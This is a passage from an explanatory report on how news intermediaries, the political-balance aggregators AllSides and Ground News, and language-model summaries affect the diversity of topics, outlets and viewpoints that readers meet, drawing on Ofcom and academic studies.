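The result for the BBC is also hard to separate from the result for homepages. More than 70 per cent of visits to BBC news began at the BBC's homepage, compared with about 10 per cent for outlets such as the Independent and the Mirror. People who go directly to a homepage are therefore very often BBC readers, which partly explains why their outlet diversity is so low. They may see more topics because the BBC covers more, because any homepage displays a mixture, or because people with broad interests like the BBC. Ofcom analysed routes and broadcasters in separate models, so its analysis can't show which explanation matters most. The pattern may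 also differ in countries without a dominant broadcaster or where fewer people go directly to news sites. The Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026) describes direct traffic in the UK as still comparatively strong.

### Why studies that count outlets look more favourable

Most earlier research counted outlets or rated their politics, and generally gave a more encouraging picture of intermediaries. Fletcher, Kalogeropoulos and Nielsen's *More diverse, more politically varied* (2023) used browsing records from a British panel. According to Ofcom, they found that the more people relied on social media and search engines rather than direct visits, the more diverse the outlets they used. News that people reached directly was more centrist but less likely to challenge their position. Ofcom places *How social network sites and other online intermediaries increase exposure to news* (2020), by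 Scharkow and colleagues, in the same line of research. The emerging consensus is that people use at least as diverse a set of outlets through intermediaries as they do directly.

Results from other countries are mostly similar, with some variation between services. In Spain, Cardenal and colleagues (2019) found that people who reached news through Google Search were more likely to see opposing views than those who went directly to outlets, but Facebook made little difference. Wojcieszak and colleagues (2022) found that both search and social media exposed Americans to more opposing news than direct visits did.

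Ofcom's findings are consistent with this work. Its researchers used the same entropy formula as Fletcher and colleagues and 21 of the same outlets, and they also found that outlet diversity rose with the use of intermediaries. When they applied the formula to the topics the same people had read about, they found that topic diversity fell with the use of intermediaries. A single reader can show both patterns, like the football fan with five newspapers.

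Topic diversity also differs from viewpoint diversity. Ofcom's software put articles on Brexit and Westminster politics into one topic, whether they supported the government or attacked it. Someone who read only arguments about Brexit from five opposing newspapers would have a very low topic diversity score, even though they had encountered more viewpoints than most people. The political studies come a little closer to measuring viewpoints because they use each outlet's leaning.

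### Who chooses to use an intermediary

None of these comparisons shows that intermediaries change what people read, because people choose how they get their news (self-selection). Someone who cares only about cricket and searches for the scores would make search appear to narrow people's reading in Ofcom's data, but would have a narrow news diet anyway. Ofcom acknowledges this and warns that its results do not establish cause.

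People may also use different routes for different purposes. A person who watches the television news every evening may go online only to follow a murder trial. Their news diet would look narrow in Ofcom's records, which don't include television, but they might know as much about the day's events as anyone who reads the BBC homepage.

Self-selection can make a service look better or worse than it is. In the Reuters Institute survey, 38 per cent of people who used AI chatbots for news were "news lovers", who follow the news often and with great interest, compared with 22 per cent of all respondents. They were also far more likely to use several outlets. Age has a similar effect. In the UK, people aged 25 to 34 are the most likely to get news from AI, at 37 per cent, and they see about 18 news sources a month, compared with 12 for all adults, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults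 use AI tools to access news*. A simple comparison would probably show that people who get news from AI see more sources, even if AI had no effect on the number they see.

Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same people over time. Jürgens and Stark (2022) did this with a panel in Germany and, like Ofcom, looked at topics. As Ofcom reports, people who used search engines and certain social media more than others had less diverse news diets. But when a person used intermediaries more often than usual, their news diet became more diverse.

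The two results are compatible. Suppose Anna searches a lot and reads news on five topics in an ordinary week, or six in a week when she searches even more. Ben rarely searches and reads news on eight topics, or nine in a week when he searches more than usual. Both read more widely when they search more, but Anna, the heavier searcher, always reads about fewer topics than Ben. A researcher with only one month of data, as Ofcom had, would see the difference between Anna and Ben but not the changes in each person's reading.

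The German results fit the idea that intermediaries widen people's reading but appeal more to those with narrow interests. They don't prove it, because a person's circumstances also change from week to week. In a week with an election and a flood, Ben may search more and read about more subjects because there is more news that interests him. Random assignment avoids this problem, and The Washington Post used it in an experiment with AI answers that also measured topic diversity.

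## Sites that show left and right coverage side by side

Ofcom counted the outlets and topics that people read but did not measure whether they saw opposing accounts of the same event. The commercial aggregators AllSides and Ground News try to increase this viewpoint diversity by sorting articles about an event by the outlet's political leaning.

AllSides launched in 2012 and does much of the work by hand. Its staff, who disclose their political leanings, choose articles on a subject from the left, centre and right and write a summary. Ground News relies on software to collect articles from more than 40,000 outlets, group them into story clusters and publish about 30,000 machine-written summaries a day, according to *The Business of Balance* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). On Ground News, a reader first sees a headline with no outlet's name, a few bullet points and a blue, white and red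 bar, with the articles further down the page. The top story on 3 September 2025 was Florida's decision to end school vaccine mandates. Of its 69 articles, 55 per cent came from centre outlets, 37 per cent from the left and 5 per cent from the right.

### How ratings become a bar

Ground News takes its political ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. It averages their ratings of each outlet and places the result on a seven-point scale (Bram, 2024, *Beyond partisan filters*). Ad Fontes told CJR that Ground News pays for its ratings, while the other two said they had no agreement with the company.

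Ad Fontes has analysts from the left, right and centre score individual articles, and has trained an AI model on their scores. Media Bias/Fact Check places outlets on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. AllSides combines several methods, including reviews by a politically mixed panel and surveys in which members of the public rate articles without knowing who published them.

The panel uses a scale from −6 to +6. AllSides counts scores between −0.99 and +0.99 as centre, scores from 1 to 2.99 on either side as "lean left" or "lean right", and anything beyond that as left or right. Outlets at −0.99 and −1.00 therefore get different labels, while outlets at −3 and −6 get the same one.

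The methods can also disagree. In 2020 almost 65 per cent of survey respondents put The Epoch Times in the centre, although AllSides had rated it right. The staff then reviewed the outlet and chose lean right. Overruling the public is defensible here because, as AllSides acknowledges, a survey covers only a small sample of an outlet's articles, without photos. But the final label then depends on the judgement of a few people. AllSides (2026) has since introduced a type of review in which panel members score content independently instead of discussing it first, which should make them less likely to sway one another.

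Ground News's bar shows what share of a story's coverage comes from each side. When one side contributes very little, Ground News may list the story as a "Blindspot". Bram gives examples from July 2021. Left-leaning outlets supplied 9 per cent of the coverage of the Biden administration's decision to turn back refugees fleeing Cuba by sea. Right-leaning outlets supplied 10 per cent of the coverage of a Republican governor's warning that vaccine misinformation was killing people.

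A low share doesn't always mean one side ignored a story. Suppose an aggregator tracks 100 left-leaning outlets, 100 centre ones and 50 right-leaning ones, and half of each group covers a flood. The right's share of the bar is only 20 per cent, although its outlets were as likely as the others to cover the flood. A fairer measure would compare the share of each side's outlets that ran the story. Missing ratings are another problem. AllSides' *Media Bias* lists just over 2,400 rated sources, about 6 per cent of the number Ground News collects from, so many smaller outlets must depend on the other two organisations for a rating or go without one.

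### Twelve outlets and one agency report

Suppose twelve outlets cover a new immigration rule. Six are rated left, three centre and three right. The nine left and centre outlets do their own reporting, but all three on the right reprint the same wire copy.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets in the bar | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) |
| Outlets with their own reporting | 6 | 3 | 0 |

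The bar shows a quarter of the coverage as right-leaning. A reader who opens all three articles on the right gets the same agency account three times and no independent right-leaning reporting. If that agency is the Associated Press, the text in those articles comes from an organisation that Ground News counts as left-leaning.

The bar still shows which outlets' audiences could have come across a story. Three right-leaning outlets chose to cover the rule, so their readers had a chance to learn of it. If the bar counted only original reporting, the right's share would be zero, and those outlets would seem to have ignored the rule. But readers would be wrong to take the bar as a count of differing accounts. An aggregator could prevent this mistake by marking reprints, since it already has to compare the articles' texts to group them.

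### What one label per outlet leaves out

An outlet's rating may be a poor guide to a particular article, even when the outlet does its own reporting. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the political slant of about a million articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. They trained a language model on 3,033 articles that experts had scored from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). About 70 per cent of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet rather than between outlets. The New York Times, for example, published columns by both Paul Krugman, on the left, and Bret Stephens, on the right.

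The model's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' on articles it had not seen, so some of the variation within outlets could be error. But the outlets' average scores agreed closely with an established outlet rating (a correlation of 0.87), so outlet ratings describe an outlet's typical article fairly well, even though many of its articles differ from that.

Differences in slant among an outlet's articles matter more on an aggregator than on a newspaper's own site. Republicans and Democrats who went straight to outlets' homepages read different outlets, but within the same outlet they read articles of nearly the same slant. On social media, where articles arrive one at a time as they do on an aggregator, they also read differently slanted articles from the same outlet. The rating organisations partly account for these differences. AllSides gives some outlets separate ratings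 for news and opinion, and Ad Fontes scores individual articles before it rates an outlet. Ground News could use such article scores where they exist, although analysts can't score thousands of new articles a day by hand.

A single left-right scale also leaves out many disagreements. Ground News put its bar on a story about Google's AI-written headlines, where the main questions are whether the headlines are accurate and how much they harm publishers. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers may both object as publishers, while two technology sites rated centre may disagree with each other. AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, accepts this criticism. In CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025), he called the current system "too confined to the left/right binary" and described a planned tool, AllStances, that would use AI to set out perhaps ten positions on a subject. Someone would still have to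 decide which positions to include, and Brechter said the team had discussed whether to present arguments for "the most horrible things you can imagine".

Another objection is that political balance doesn't measure truth. If nine outlets report a false claim and one corrects it, the bar shows only how the ten lean. Ground News rates outlets for factuality, but only paying users can see those ratings. AllSides refuses to rate accuracy "because we're not a Ministry of Truth" and points out that an accurate publication can still be biased. That is a fair defence of keeping the two ratings separate, but it doesn't help a reader who assumes that all three columns are equally well founded.

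### Systems that compare the articles themselves

Researchers have built several systems that look for differences in the articles instead of relying on outlets' reputations. NewsCube, a Korean system from 2009, grouped articles on an event by the aspect they emphasised, so readers could move from one to another. DiversiNews let readers re-sort articles by subtopic, by the publisher's location or by how positive they were, and its summary of the event changed to match.

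*Newsalyze* (Hamborg, Heinser and colleagues, 2021) groups articles by how they portray people. The software first finds every mention of each person, including mentions under different descriptions. A language model then scores each mention as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). For each person, the software adds up the scores, giving more weight to mentions near the start of the article, and divides the total by the number of mentions of the article's most-mentioned person.

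Suppose an article mentions the president eight times, once favourably, five times critically and twice neutrally, and a senator twice, both times favourably. Ignoring the extra weight for early mentions, the president's score is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5 and the senator's is 2/8 = 0.25. The software sorts the articles into three groups, putting those with similar scores together. A simpler version considers only the person the articles mention most overall. Readers see a typical article from each group side by side.

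This method can find disagreement that outlet ratings miss. For coverage of a 2019 American budget deal, sorting articles by their outlets' politics produced three groups that all presented the deal favourably. Newsalyze found one group that treated the deal as political hypocrisy, another that stressed benefits for the economy and a third that stressed benefits for the military. But Newsalyze can only detect disagreement that affects how articles portray people. In the earlier chemical plant example, an article that mentions the inspector's warning could get the same scores as one that omits it.

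NewsComp places two articles side by side, and readers draw lines between matching statements and mark important statements that appear in only one. It is the only one of these systems in which readers are directly asked to identify the kind of dissenting detail that aggregation tends to lose. In *NewsComp*, Bhuiyan, Lee and colleagues (2023) first tried to match the statements with software, but all six people who tested that version found the matches inaccurate. Readers also did poorly on both tasks compared with two experts, and they were less precise at picking out important differences than at finding similarities.

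### Noticing bias

The most detailed test of side-by-side displays is Hamborg and colleagues' experiment with 160 Americans. Each participant went through two news events, and most saw an overview of articles about each event. The researchers removed photos and outlets' names and used a conjoint design, randomly varying several features of the overview independently to estimate the effect of each. Some participants saw a plain list like the one on Google News. Others saw the articles in three groups, with labels that either explained the grouping or were neutral, such as "Perspective 1".

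The main question was how much the overview made people want to compare and contrast the articles. The table gives the increase over the plain list, in per cent.

| Articles grouped by | Explained labels | Neutral labels |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's politics | 21.3 | 8.5 (not significant) |
| Portrayal of the main person | 17.8 | 13.4 |
| Portrayal of everyone | not tested | 17.5 |
| Chance | not tested | 6.7 (not significant) |

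Left, centre and right columns had the largest effect, but only when readers knew what the columns were. With neutral labels, sorting by outlets' politics did little better than sorting at random. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the words "left" and "right", which lead people to expect disagreement, and less from differences they find in the articles. The groups based on portrayal worked even without an explanation. But the experiment was too small to establish which grouping is best, because each estimate has a standard error of about five or six points.

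Practice may also affect which layout makes readers want to compare coverage. On the first event, only the left-right columns with explained labels had a significant effect. On the second, groups based on how articles portrayed the main person, with explained labels, raised the desire to compare by 28.1 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for left-right columns. About 30 per cent of those who saw the explained portrayal groups found the descriptions somewhat confusing.

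Readers who want to compare articles don't necessarily recognise bias in them. In *Enabling News Consumers to View and Understand Biased News Coverage*, Spinde, Hamborg and colleagues (2021) tested an overview modelled on AllSides with about 120 Americans. Those who saw it judged the bias of the articles they read afterwards no differently from those who didn't. In the Newsalyze study, too, the extra features on the pages for individual articles had almost no effect. NewsComp did somewhat better. Among its 109 participants, those who compared two very different articles on immigration rated their credibility differently from a control group, but those who compared two similar articles on abortion did not. The control group read about two separate events and marked nothing, so the effect could come from reading two accounts of one event or from marking them.

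Political bias labels on single articles did not change how biased readers thought the articles were in two experiments with 394 and 616 Americans, reported in *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* (Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks, 2023). The labels also had no consistent effect on the articles' credibility. In the first experiment, people read a neutral article with a left, centre or right label, or with none. In the second, the articles were slanted, and the label either identified the slant or falsely called the article centre. Readers of left-leaning articles thought the false centre label was more accurate than the true left one. NoBias, a company that makes such labels, funded the research, so the sponsor's interests are unlikely to explain the weak results.

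More recent work suggests that highlighting biased words helps people notice bias better than rating the outlet does. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, divided 214 people among six kinds of indicator and a control group. One indicator placed the outlet on a five-point political scale based on AllSides ratings, and another highlighted the biased words in the text. The participants then had to find biased words in new statements without help. Those who had seen highlights did better, and those who had seen a gauge of the amount of bias did somewhat better, but the outlet scale made no such difference. This makes sense, because an outlet's rating doesn't show which words are loaded. However, each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) also found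 that people who saw highlights learned to recognise biased sentences on new subjects, but the highlights didn't consistently help them classify whole articles.

### Choosing what to read

Rating organisations hope that people who can see an outlet's politics will read more widely. Julie Mastrine of AllSides told Poynter (2021) that ratings make it easier to identify different perspectives and read across the spectrum. The same ratings also make it easier to avoid outlets on the other side.

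In Bruchmann and colleagues' second experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use labels to choose different kinds of article. Conservatives gave right-leaning articles 5.2 and left-leaning ones 4.1, while liberals gave left-leaning articles 4.6 and right-leaning ones 3.7. Both groups gave centre articles about 5, so the labels might draw people towards the middle as well as towards their own side. Participants were only predicting their behaviour, but an experiment that measured demand for a newsletter found a similar preference for people's own side. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2022), in *The Demand for News*, changed what Americans believed about an outlet's bias, and demand fell only when the bias went against the reader's own politics.

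People can end up with a more balanced selection of outlets when changing whom they follow is easy. In early 2025, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, showed Facebook users the outlets they already followed and twelve they didn't, drawn from across the political spectrum, and let them follow or unfollow each with one click. One group saw no ratings, another saw each outlet's political slant and a third saw its reliability. In all three groups, the average slant of the outlets people followed moved closer to the centre than in a control group. The combined effect was 0.24 standard deviations, about half the gap between partisans and independents, and it was still there four weeks later.

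The slant labels made little difference, probably because most people already had a fairly good idea of which way their outlets leaned. They knew much less about reliability. Reliability ratings helped when they came with one-click buttons, but another group that got the ratings without the buttons changed almost nothing.

Participants reached a more balanced average mainly by adding outlets from the other side rather than switching to centrist ones. Following an outlet raised their chance of visiting its website in the next month by about 11 percentage points. This is encouraging for Ground News and AllSides, which also make outlets from both sides easy to find, and it suggests that the selection of outlets may do more good than the labels. Spinde and colleagues report some support from NewsCube, whose user study found that people read more articles covering different aspects. A comparison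 site's effect on its own readers could still be smaller, because people who sign up for one may already read widely.

### Changing one's mind

To test whether Blindspot stories change opinions, Bram varied the stories in Ground News's weekly newsletter. In July 2021, subscribers received one of two versions, each with different stories from a set of four. The four stories were about Cuban refugees, vaccine misinformation, the origins of Covid-19 and Russian interference in American elections. Surveys before and after the newsletter measured the opinions of 1,234 people.

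Three of the four stories had no measurable effect on anyone's views. The fourth covered the Biden administration's decision to turn back Cuban refugees. Democrats who received it came to see the two parties as closer on the issue, and Republicans became more favourable to admitting the refugees. Bram suggests that the story surprised both groups because Biden had promised to admit more refugees.

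The Republican result is weaker evidence for Blindspots than it seems, because left-leaning outlets had neglected the story and Republicans were reading coverage from their own side. Only the Democrats were reading something their usual outlets had probably left out, and it changed their view of the parties but not their own position on refugees. The Republican result also rests on only about 110 people who were sent the story, and it fell just short of statistical significance among those known to have opened the email.

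Subscribers to a newsletter about neglected stories are probably more open to such stories than most people, so a general audience might respond even less. But one story in one email is little exposure, and the second survey went out the day after the newsletter. Someone who reads the other side's coverage every week for a year might change more, or might just understand opponents better without agreeing with them.

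## What language models leave out when they merge articles

A comparison site keeps the original articles on the page, so a reader who doubts one account can open another. A multi-document summary replaces them with a single text. Ground News publishes such summaries, and AI assistants write a new one whenever somebody asks about the news. A summary can mislead readers about how much the articles agree even if every sentence in it is accurate.

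### How a dissenting detail drops out

In the earlier example of the chemical plant, forty outlets covered the explosion and only the city's newspaper reported that an inspector had warned the company. If each article has 600 words, the cluster has 24,000, and a 150-word summary has room for one word out of every 160. A summary that short has to leave out almost everything, whether a person or a machine writes it.

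Many summarisation systems rely on how often something appears and therefore favour majority views, according to Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. Frequency is a sensible guide up to a point, since a fact in thirty-nine of forty articles is probably central to the event. But reprints can distort the count. If thirty of the forty articles reprint one agency report and only one other article includes a warning, removing the duplicates raises the warning's share from one in forty to one in eleven. That is still a small minority, but the warning has a much better chance of being included in the summary.

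Contradictions can also disappear when a model writes a coherent paragraph. Suppose the company says nobody ever raised concerns about the tank. A model might reconcile this with the newspaper's report by writing that "questions remain about safety at the plant". Neither side could object to that sentence, but it leaves out both the warning and the company's denial. Aghaebe and colleagues describe summaries of this kind as projecting "a consensus that does not exist". They argue that the cause is how models combine information, not a lack of it.

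### How many differing answers survive

Measuring this kind of loss requires a list of the points on which articles differ. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiverseSumm, a dataset of such lists for 245 Google News stories with ten articles each. A language model proposed questions that many of the articles answered in different ways, software extracted and grouped the answers, and people checked the results. For the chemical plant explosion, a question might be who was responsible. The average story had about 2.5 questions with 3.4 different answers each, or eight to nine answers in all.

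The researchers wrote prompts to get as many of these answers as possible into the summaries. Human judges then checked whether each sentence was faithful to the articles and counted how many of the answers each summary included.

| Model | Faithful sentences | Answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K | 98.4% | 35.7% |
| LongChat-7B-16K | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.4% | 13.4% |

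GPT-4's summaries were very accurate but included only about three of the eight or nine answers. Some of the others may have been lost before it wrote anything, because it could not process ten whole articles and the researchers first reduced each one to its five most important sentences. But GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K received the full articles and still left out nearly two-thirds of the answers, which supports the view that the omissions come from difficulty combining information.

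Models that received the full articles tended to underuse those in the middle of the input and were best at covering common answers. Models that worked from five sentences per article did better on rare answers, perhaps because every article contributed the same amount. An aggregator could do the same by removing reprints, then taking a fixed number of sentences from each remaining article before merging them.

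DiverseSumm probably overstates how often summaries keep dissenting details. It included a question only if at least 30 per cent of a story's sources answered it. It would exclude the question of whether anyone had warned the chemical company, because only one newspaper addressed it. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) partly fills this gap by adding ten questions for each article, whether or not other articles answer them. It also tests a method that first selects key points from the articles, then has a model rewrite only those points.

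The models in the 2023 test are now several generations old. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on DiverseSumm and four other datasets, which contained Chinese novels, scientific papers, recorded talks and European laws. Human raters, who did not know who or what had written each summary, ranked the human version above a given model's 66 to 90 per cent of the time. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

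These are averages over all five kinds of text. The news comparison is also slightly awkward because the news dataset, DiverseSumm, originally came with questions and answers rather than written summaries. Liu and colleagues also commissioned 24 new summaries per dataset from people who were not allowed to use AI, which give better evidence. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness was larger with these summaries than with the original references on every dataset, including DiverseSumm.

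Newer models therefore still seem to leave out more of what matters than careful people do, and their smoother prose may make this harder to notice. But the raters judged overall informativeness and did not count what share of the conflicting answers each summary included, so the results cannot show whether that share has risen from 37 per cent in 2023. A summary that omitted the inspector could still score well if it included every widely reported fact about the explosion.

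### Left, centre and right in one summary

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested whether merged summaries preserve the political balance of the articles. The dataset, FairNews, contains 742 American articles about 181 events. Each event is covered by at least one left, one centre and one right outlet, as rated by AllSides. Most events have only three or four articles, and no event's articles total more than 5,000 words.

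Thirteen open models from three families (Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) summarised each event, and software scored the summaries on five measures:

- Neutralisation is the share of sentences with neutral sentiment.
- Equal Fairness is the gap between the largest and smallest shares of sentences that a classifier labels left, centre or right. A smaller gap is better.
- Ratio Fairness is the distance between the mix of outlets in the input and the mix of leanings that the classifier detects in the summary. A smaller distance is better.
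- Entity Coverage is the share of people, places and organisations in the articles that the summary also names.
- Entity Sentiment Similarity compares the sentiment towards the two most frequently named entities in the articles and in the summary. It is also a distance, so lower is better.

The researchers conclude that medium-sized models are usually fairer than the largest ones. The table shows the medium and largest model in each family, with their sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

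| Model | Gap between leanings (points) | Distance from input | Neutral sentences | Entities kept | Sentiment distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 48 | 0.54 | 49% | 10.3% | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 58 | 0.52 | 45% | 9.1% | 0.296 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59 | 0.41 | 44% | 8.2% | 0.287 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 61 | 0.42 | 42% | 6.7% | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55 | 0.47 | 41% | 9.3% | 0.282 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 50 | 0.59 | 53% | 8.0% | 0.297 |

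The medium model does better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often by very little. For Qwen, the result also depends on which model counts as medium, since the 32B version beats the 72B version on only two of the five measures. These results suggest that an aggregator can't make its summaries fairer just by paying for a larger model.

All the models kept few names, mainly because a summary of 250 to 400 words has no room for dozens of people and institutions. But cuts for length can have political effects. In one of the researchers' examples, the articles on the investigation into Russian interference in American elections named 74 entities and the summary named eight. The eight included Donald Trump and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani but none of the Democratic critics in the articles.

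### The missing centre

In a separate test, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi used only events with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so a balanced summary would have about a third of each. Across the 13 models, centrist content made up 4 to 22 per cent. Right-leaning content made up more than a third for every model, reaching 66 per cent for the largest Gemma. The smallest Qwen produced 54 per cent left-leaning content.

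Part of this result may come from the measurement. The input shares come from ratings of whole outlets, whereas the output shares come from a classifier that reads the summary. If that classifier rarely labels any text as centrist, even a balanced summary will appear to lack a centre. Running the classifier on the original articles would show how large this error is. Outlet ratings also add some error, since much of the variation in slant is between articles from the same outlet.

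It is also plausible that models really do favor partisan articles over centrist ones. Centrist articles often consist of facts that the other articles also contain, while partisan articles add memorable accusations, which give a model more material for a lively paragraph. Someone who read only the summary would see a sharper conflict than someone who read all three articles. This is a different failure from smoothing disagreement away, but a summary can do both if it keeps the loudest quarrel and drops the less familiar objections.

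The order of the articles made no detectable difference. The researchers put a left, centre or right article first and compared each arrangement with a random order, for every model and measure. None of the 195 tests was statistically significant. If the tests were independent, about ten should fall below the 5 per cent level by chance, so the tests may have been too cautious or too closely related. The average effect was also tiny. Human readers are much more sensitive to order, as D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment with lists of headlines showed. But FairNews clusters are small, and models neglected the middle articles in DiverseSumm, so the order test is worth repeating with ten or forty articles.

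### Four prompts and a judge

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi then tried four prompts to make the medium models fairer. One told the model to separate fact from opinion and balance perspectives, and another told it that it was an unbiased summariser. A structured prompt gave more detailed instructions, such as to identify the different sides and acknowledge when an article was one-sided. The most detailed prompt named each article's publisher and political leaning and asked for proportional coverage.

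The structured prompt gave the most consistent results, but no prompt worked well for every model and measure. Including the publishers' leanings in the prompt made the language more neutral than any other approach did, but it also reduced quality the most. For Gemma 12B, a standard measure of word overlap between the summary and the articles fell from 0.374 to 0.342. All four prompts also tended to reduce the number of entities in the summary, which may be because balancing two sides leaves less space for anyone who belongs to neither.

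Sentiment towards named people hardly changed under any prompt. In one example, about 95 per cent of the articles' mentions of Robert Mueller, who led the Russia investigation, were neutral. The summary mentioned him in three sentences, two of them negative, and called the investigation "controversial". The researchers suspect that the models encode sentiment too deeply for instructions to change it. They may be right, but they did not examine the models' internals. The measure may also be too noisy to show modest improvements, because it covers just two entities per event and a summary may mention each only a few times.

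Neutral wording can distort an article. Giuliani complained when a judge jailed Trump's former campaign chairman, saying that jail was for someone "trying to kill witnesses, not just talking to witnesses". One summary included only his view that the conduct was not severe enough for prison. This wording raised the summary's neutrality score but removed evidence of how heated the dispute was.

Finally, the researchers had the largest model in each family compare the family's summaries in pairs and choose the fairest. This left Qwen's scores almost unchanged and improved Llama's only on the gap between leanings. Gemma's summaries came closer to the input mix but scored worse on most other measures. The judge's instructions may be partly responsible. The researchers told it to look for equal representation of all viewpoints and also for emphasis that matched the original sources, but a summary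 can't provide both when the sources are unbalanced.

FairNews used models from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues did not classify the political content of the newer models' summaries. The scores may therefore be out of date, but the measures still conflict because of how they are defined.

### Equal shares or proportional shares

Suppose 60 per cent of the articles on an event come from left outlets, 20 per cent from the centre and 20 per cent from the right. The table compares four possible summaries.

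| Left, centre and right in the summary | Gap between largest and smallest share | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | 40 points | 0 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 10 points | 0.3 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 0 points | 0.4 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 70 points | 0.3 |

The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other, with each share multiplied by how far it moves. Left and centre are one unit apart, as are centre and right. Changing 60, 20, 20 (left, centre, right) to 40, 30, 30 means moving 10 percentage points from left to centre (0.1 × 1 = 0.1) and 10 from left to right (0.1 × 2 = 0.2), for a total of 0.3.

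A proportional summary has the best possible distance but a large gap, and reducing the gap to 10 points raises the distance to 0.3. The distance also doesn't show who benefits from a change. The summaries at 40, 30, 30 and 80, 10, 10 are both 0.3 from the input, although the first gives the smaller groups larger shares and the second gives them smaller ones. Someone worried about lost dissent would need to look at the shares.

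Proportional representation is appealing because it requires no separate judgement about how much space each side deserves, but the proportions in a cluster depend on which outlets the aggregator collects, where it sets the similarity threshold and whether it counts reprints. If left outlets in the example mostly ran the same agency report, removing duplicates might reduce their share from 60 to 30 per cent, and a summary that matched either figure could count as proportional.

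Equal representation protects small groups from being outnumbered, but it can create false balance, the impression that two positions have similar support when the evidence strongly favours one. If thirty-eight articles report the results of a large vaccine trial and two dismiss them because of a rumour, a summary that gives each side half the space would mislead its readers. It would also reward anyone who publishes a contrary article just to get that view into the summary.

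For questions of fact, weighting claims by evidence works better than either rule. The inspector's warning appears in one of forty articles, so a strictly proportional 200-word summary would give it five words. But if the newspaper has a copy of the inspector's letter, the warning deserves a full sentence, however few outlets report it. By the same standard, the vaccine rumour deserves little space, and might deserve none.

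The difficulty is that somebody has to judge the evidence. AllSides declines to do this when it rates outlets. A model that did it for thousands of stories a day without telling readers would have far more influence than any rating panel, and its mistakes would be hard to spot. There may also be little evidence on the first day of a story, and evidence can inform an argument about whether a tax is fair but can't settle it.

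Attribution avoids some of these problems. A model could write that the city's newspaper, citing an inspector's letter, reports a warning a year before the explosion, and that the company denies receiving one. That takes about 25 words and presents the dispute without settling who is right. The model still has to select the dispute for inclusion, but readers can see the basis for the claim and check it.

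### Settling what the sources say before writing

Systems can also preserve disagreement by identifying what the sources say before a model writes any prose. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a simple demonstration system that summarizes the arguments for and against a position separately, then merges the two summaries. Readers can compare the merged summary with the other two to see what it left out. But the system starts from Reddit discussions, and the researchers did little to test whether the summaries accurately reflect the original views.

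Aghaebe and colleagues developed a more formal method and tested it on film reviews. First, a language model reduces each review to a list of opinions, such as a positive view of the plot and a negative view of the script. Software then finds the overall verdict that disagrees least with the reviews taken together. Finally, a language model turns that verdict into a paragraph.

Suppose software merges three film reviews by choosing the verdict with the fewest total disagreements with the critics. Ana likes the plot and the script, Ben likes only the plot, and Carla likes only the script. The verdict "good plot, good script" disagrees with Ben on one point and Carla on one, for a total of 2. The total is 3 for "good plot, bad script", 3 for "bad plot, good script" and 4 for "bad plot, bad script". The software therefore chooses "good plot, good script", although two of the three critics had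 a complaint. Ties can produce a mixed verdict, but the merged version can still omit a clear minority view.

Belief merging, as the researchers call their method, did better in practice than this example suggests, at least with weak models. A language model scored each summary from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including how clearly it expressed the contrasts between critics. The table compares belief merging with a prompt that asked a model to fuse the reviews directly.

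| Model | Contrast score, direct fusion | Contrast score, belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Belief merging greatly improved the small Llama models' summaries, partly because their direct summaries were often incomplete or unusable. The Qwen models hardly changed. GPT-5 expressed contrasts less clearly with belief merging but better preserved whether opinions were positive or negative. The researchers read summaries for 50 films themselves and found that belief merging suppressed fewer minority views, especially with Llama. An aggregator that uses a small model to save money could gain a lot from the method, while one that uses a strong model might do as well by asking it directly for the disagreements.

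News would be harder to merge than film reviews. The researchers looked for opinions on seven fixed aspects of a film, including its plot, script and pacing. Nobody can draw up such a list for an explosion that has just happened, and a list of likely subjects such as casualties, causes and road closures might have no place for an inspector's letter. If the extraction step did record the warning, however, merging could give it more weight than a count of articles would. The other thirty-nine articles omit the warning without contradicting it, and software that treated an omission as no opinion would not count them against it.

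### AI assistants and questions about the news

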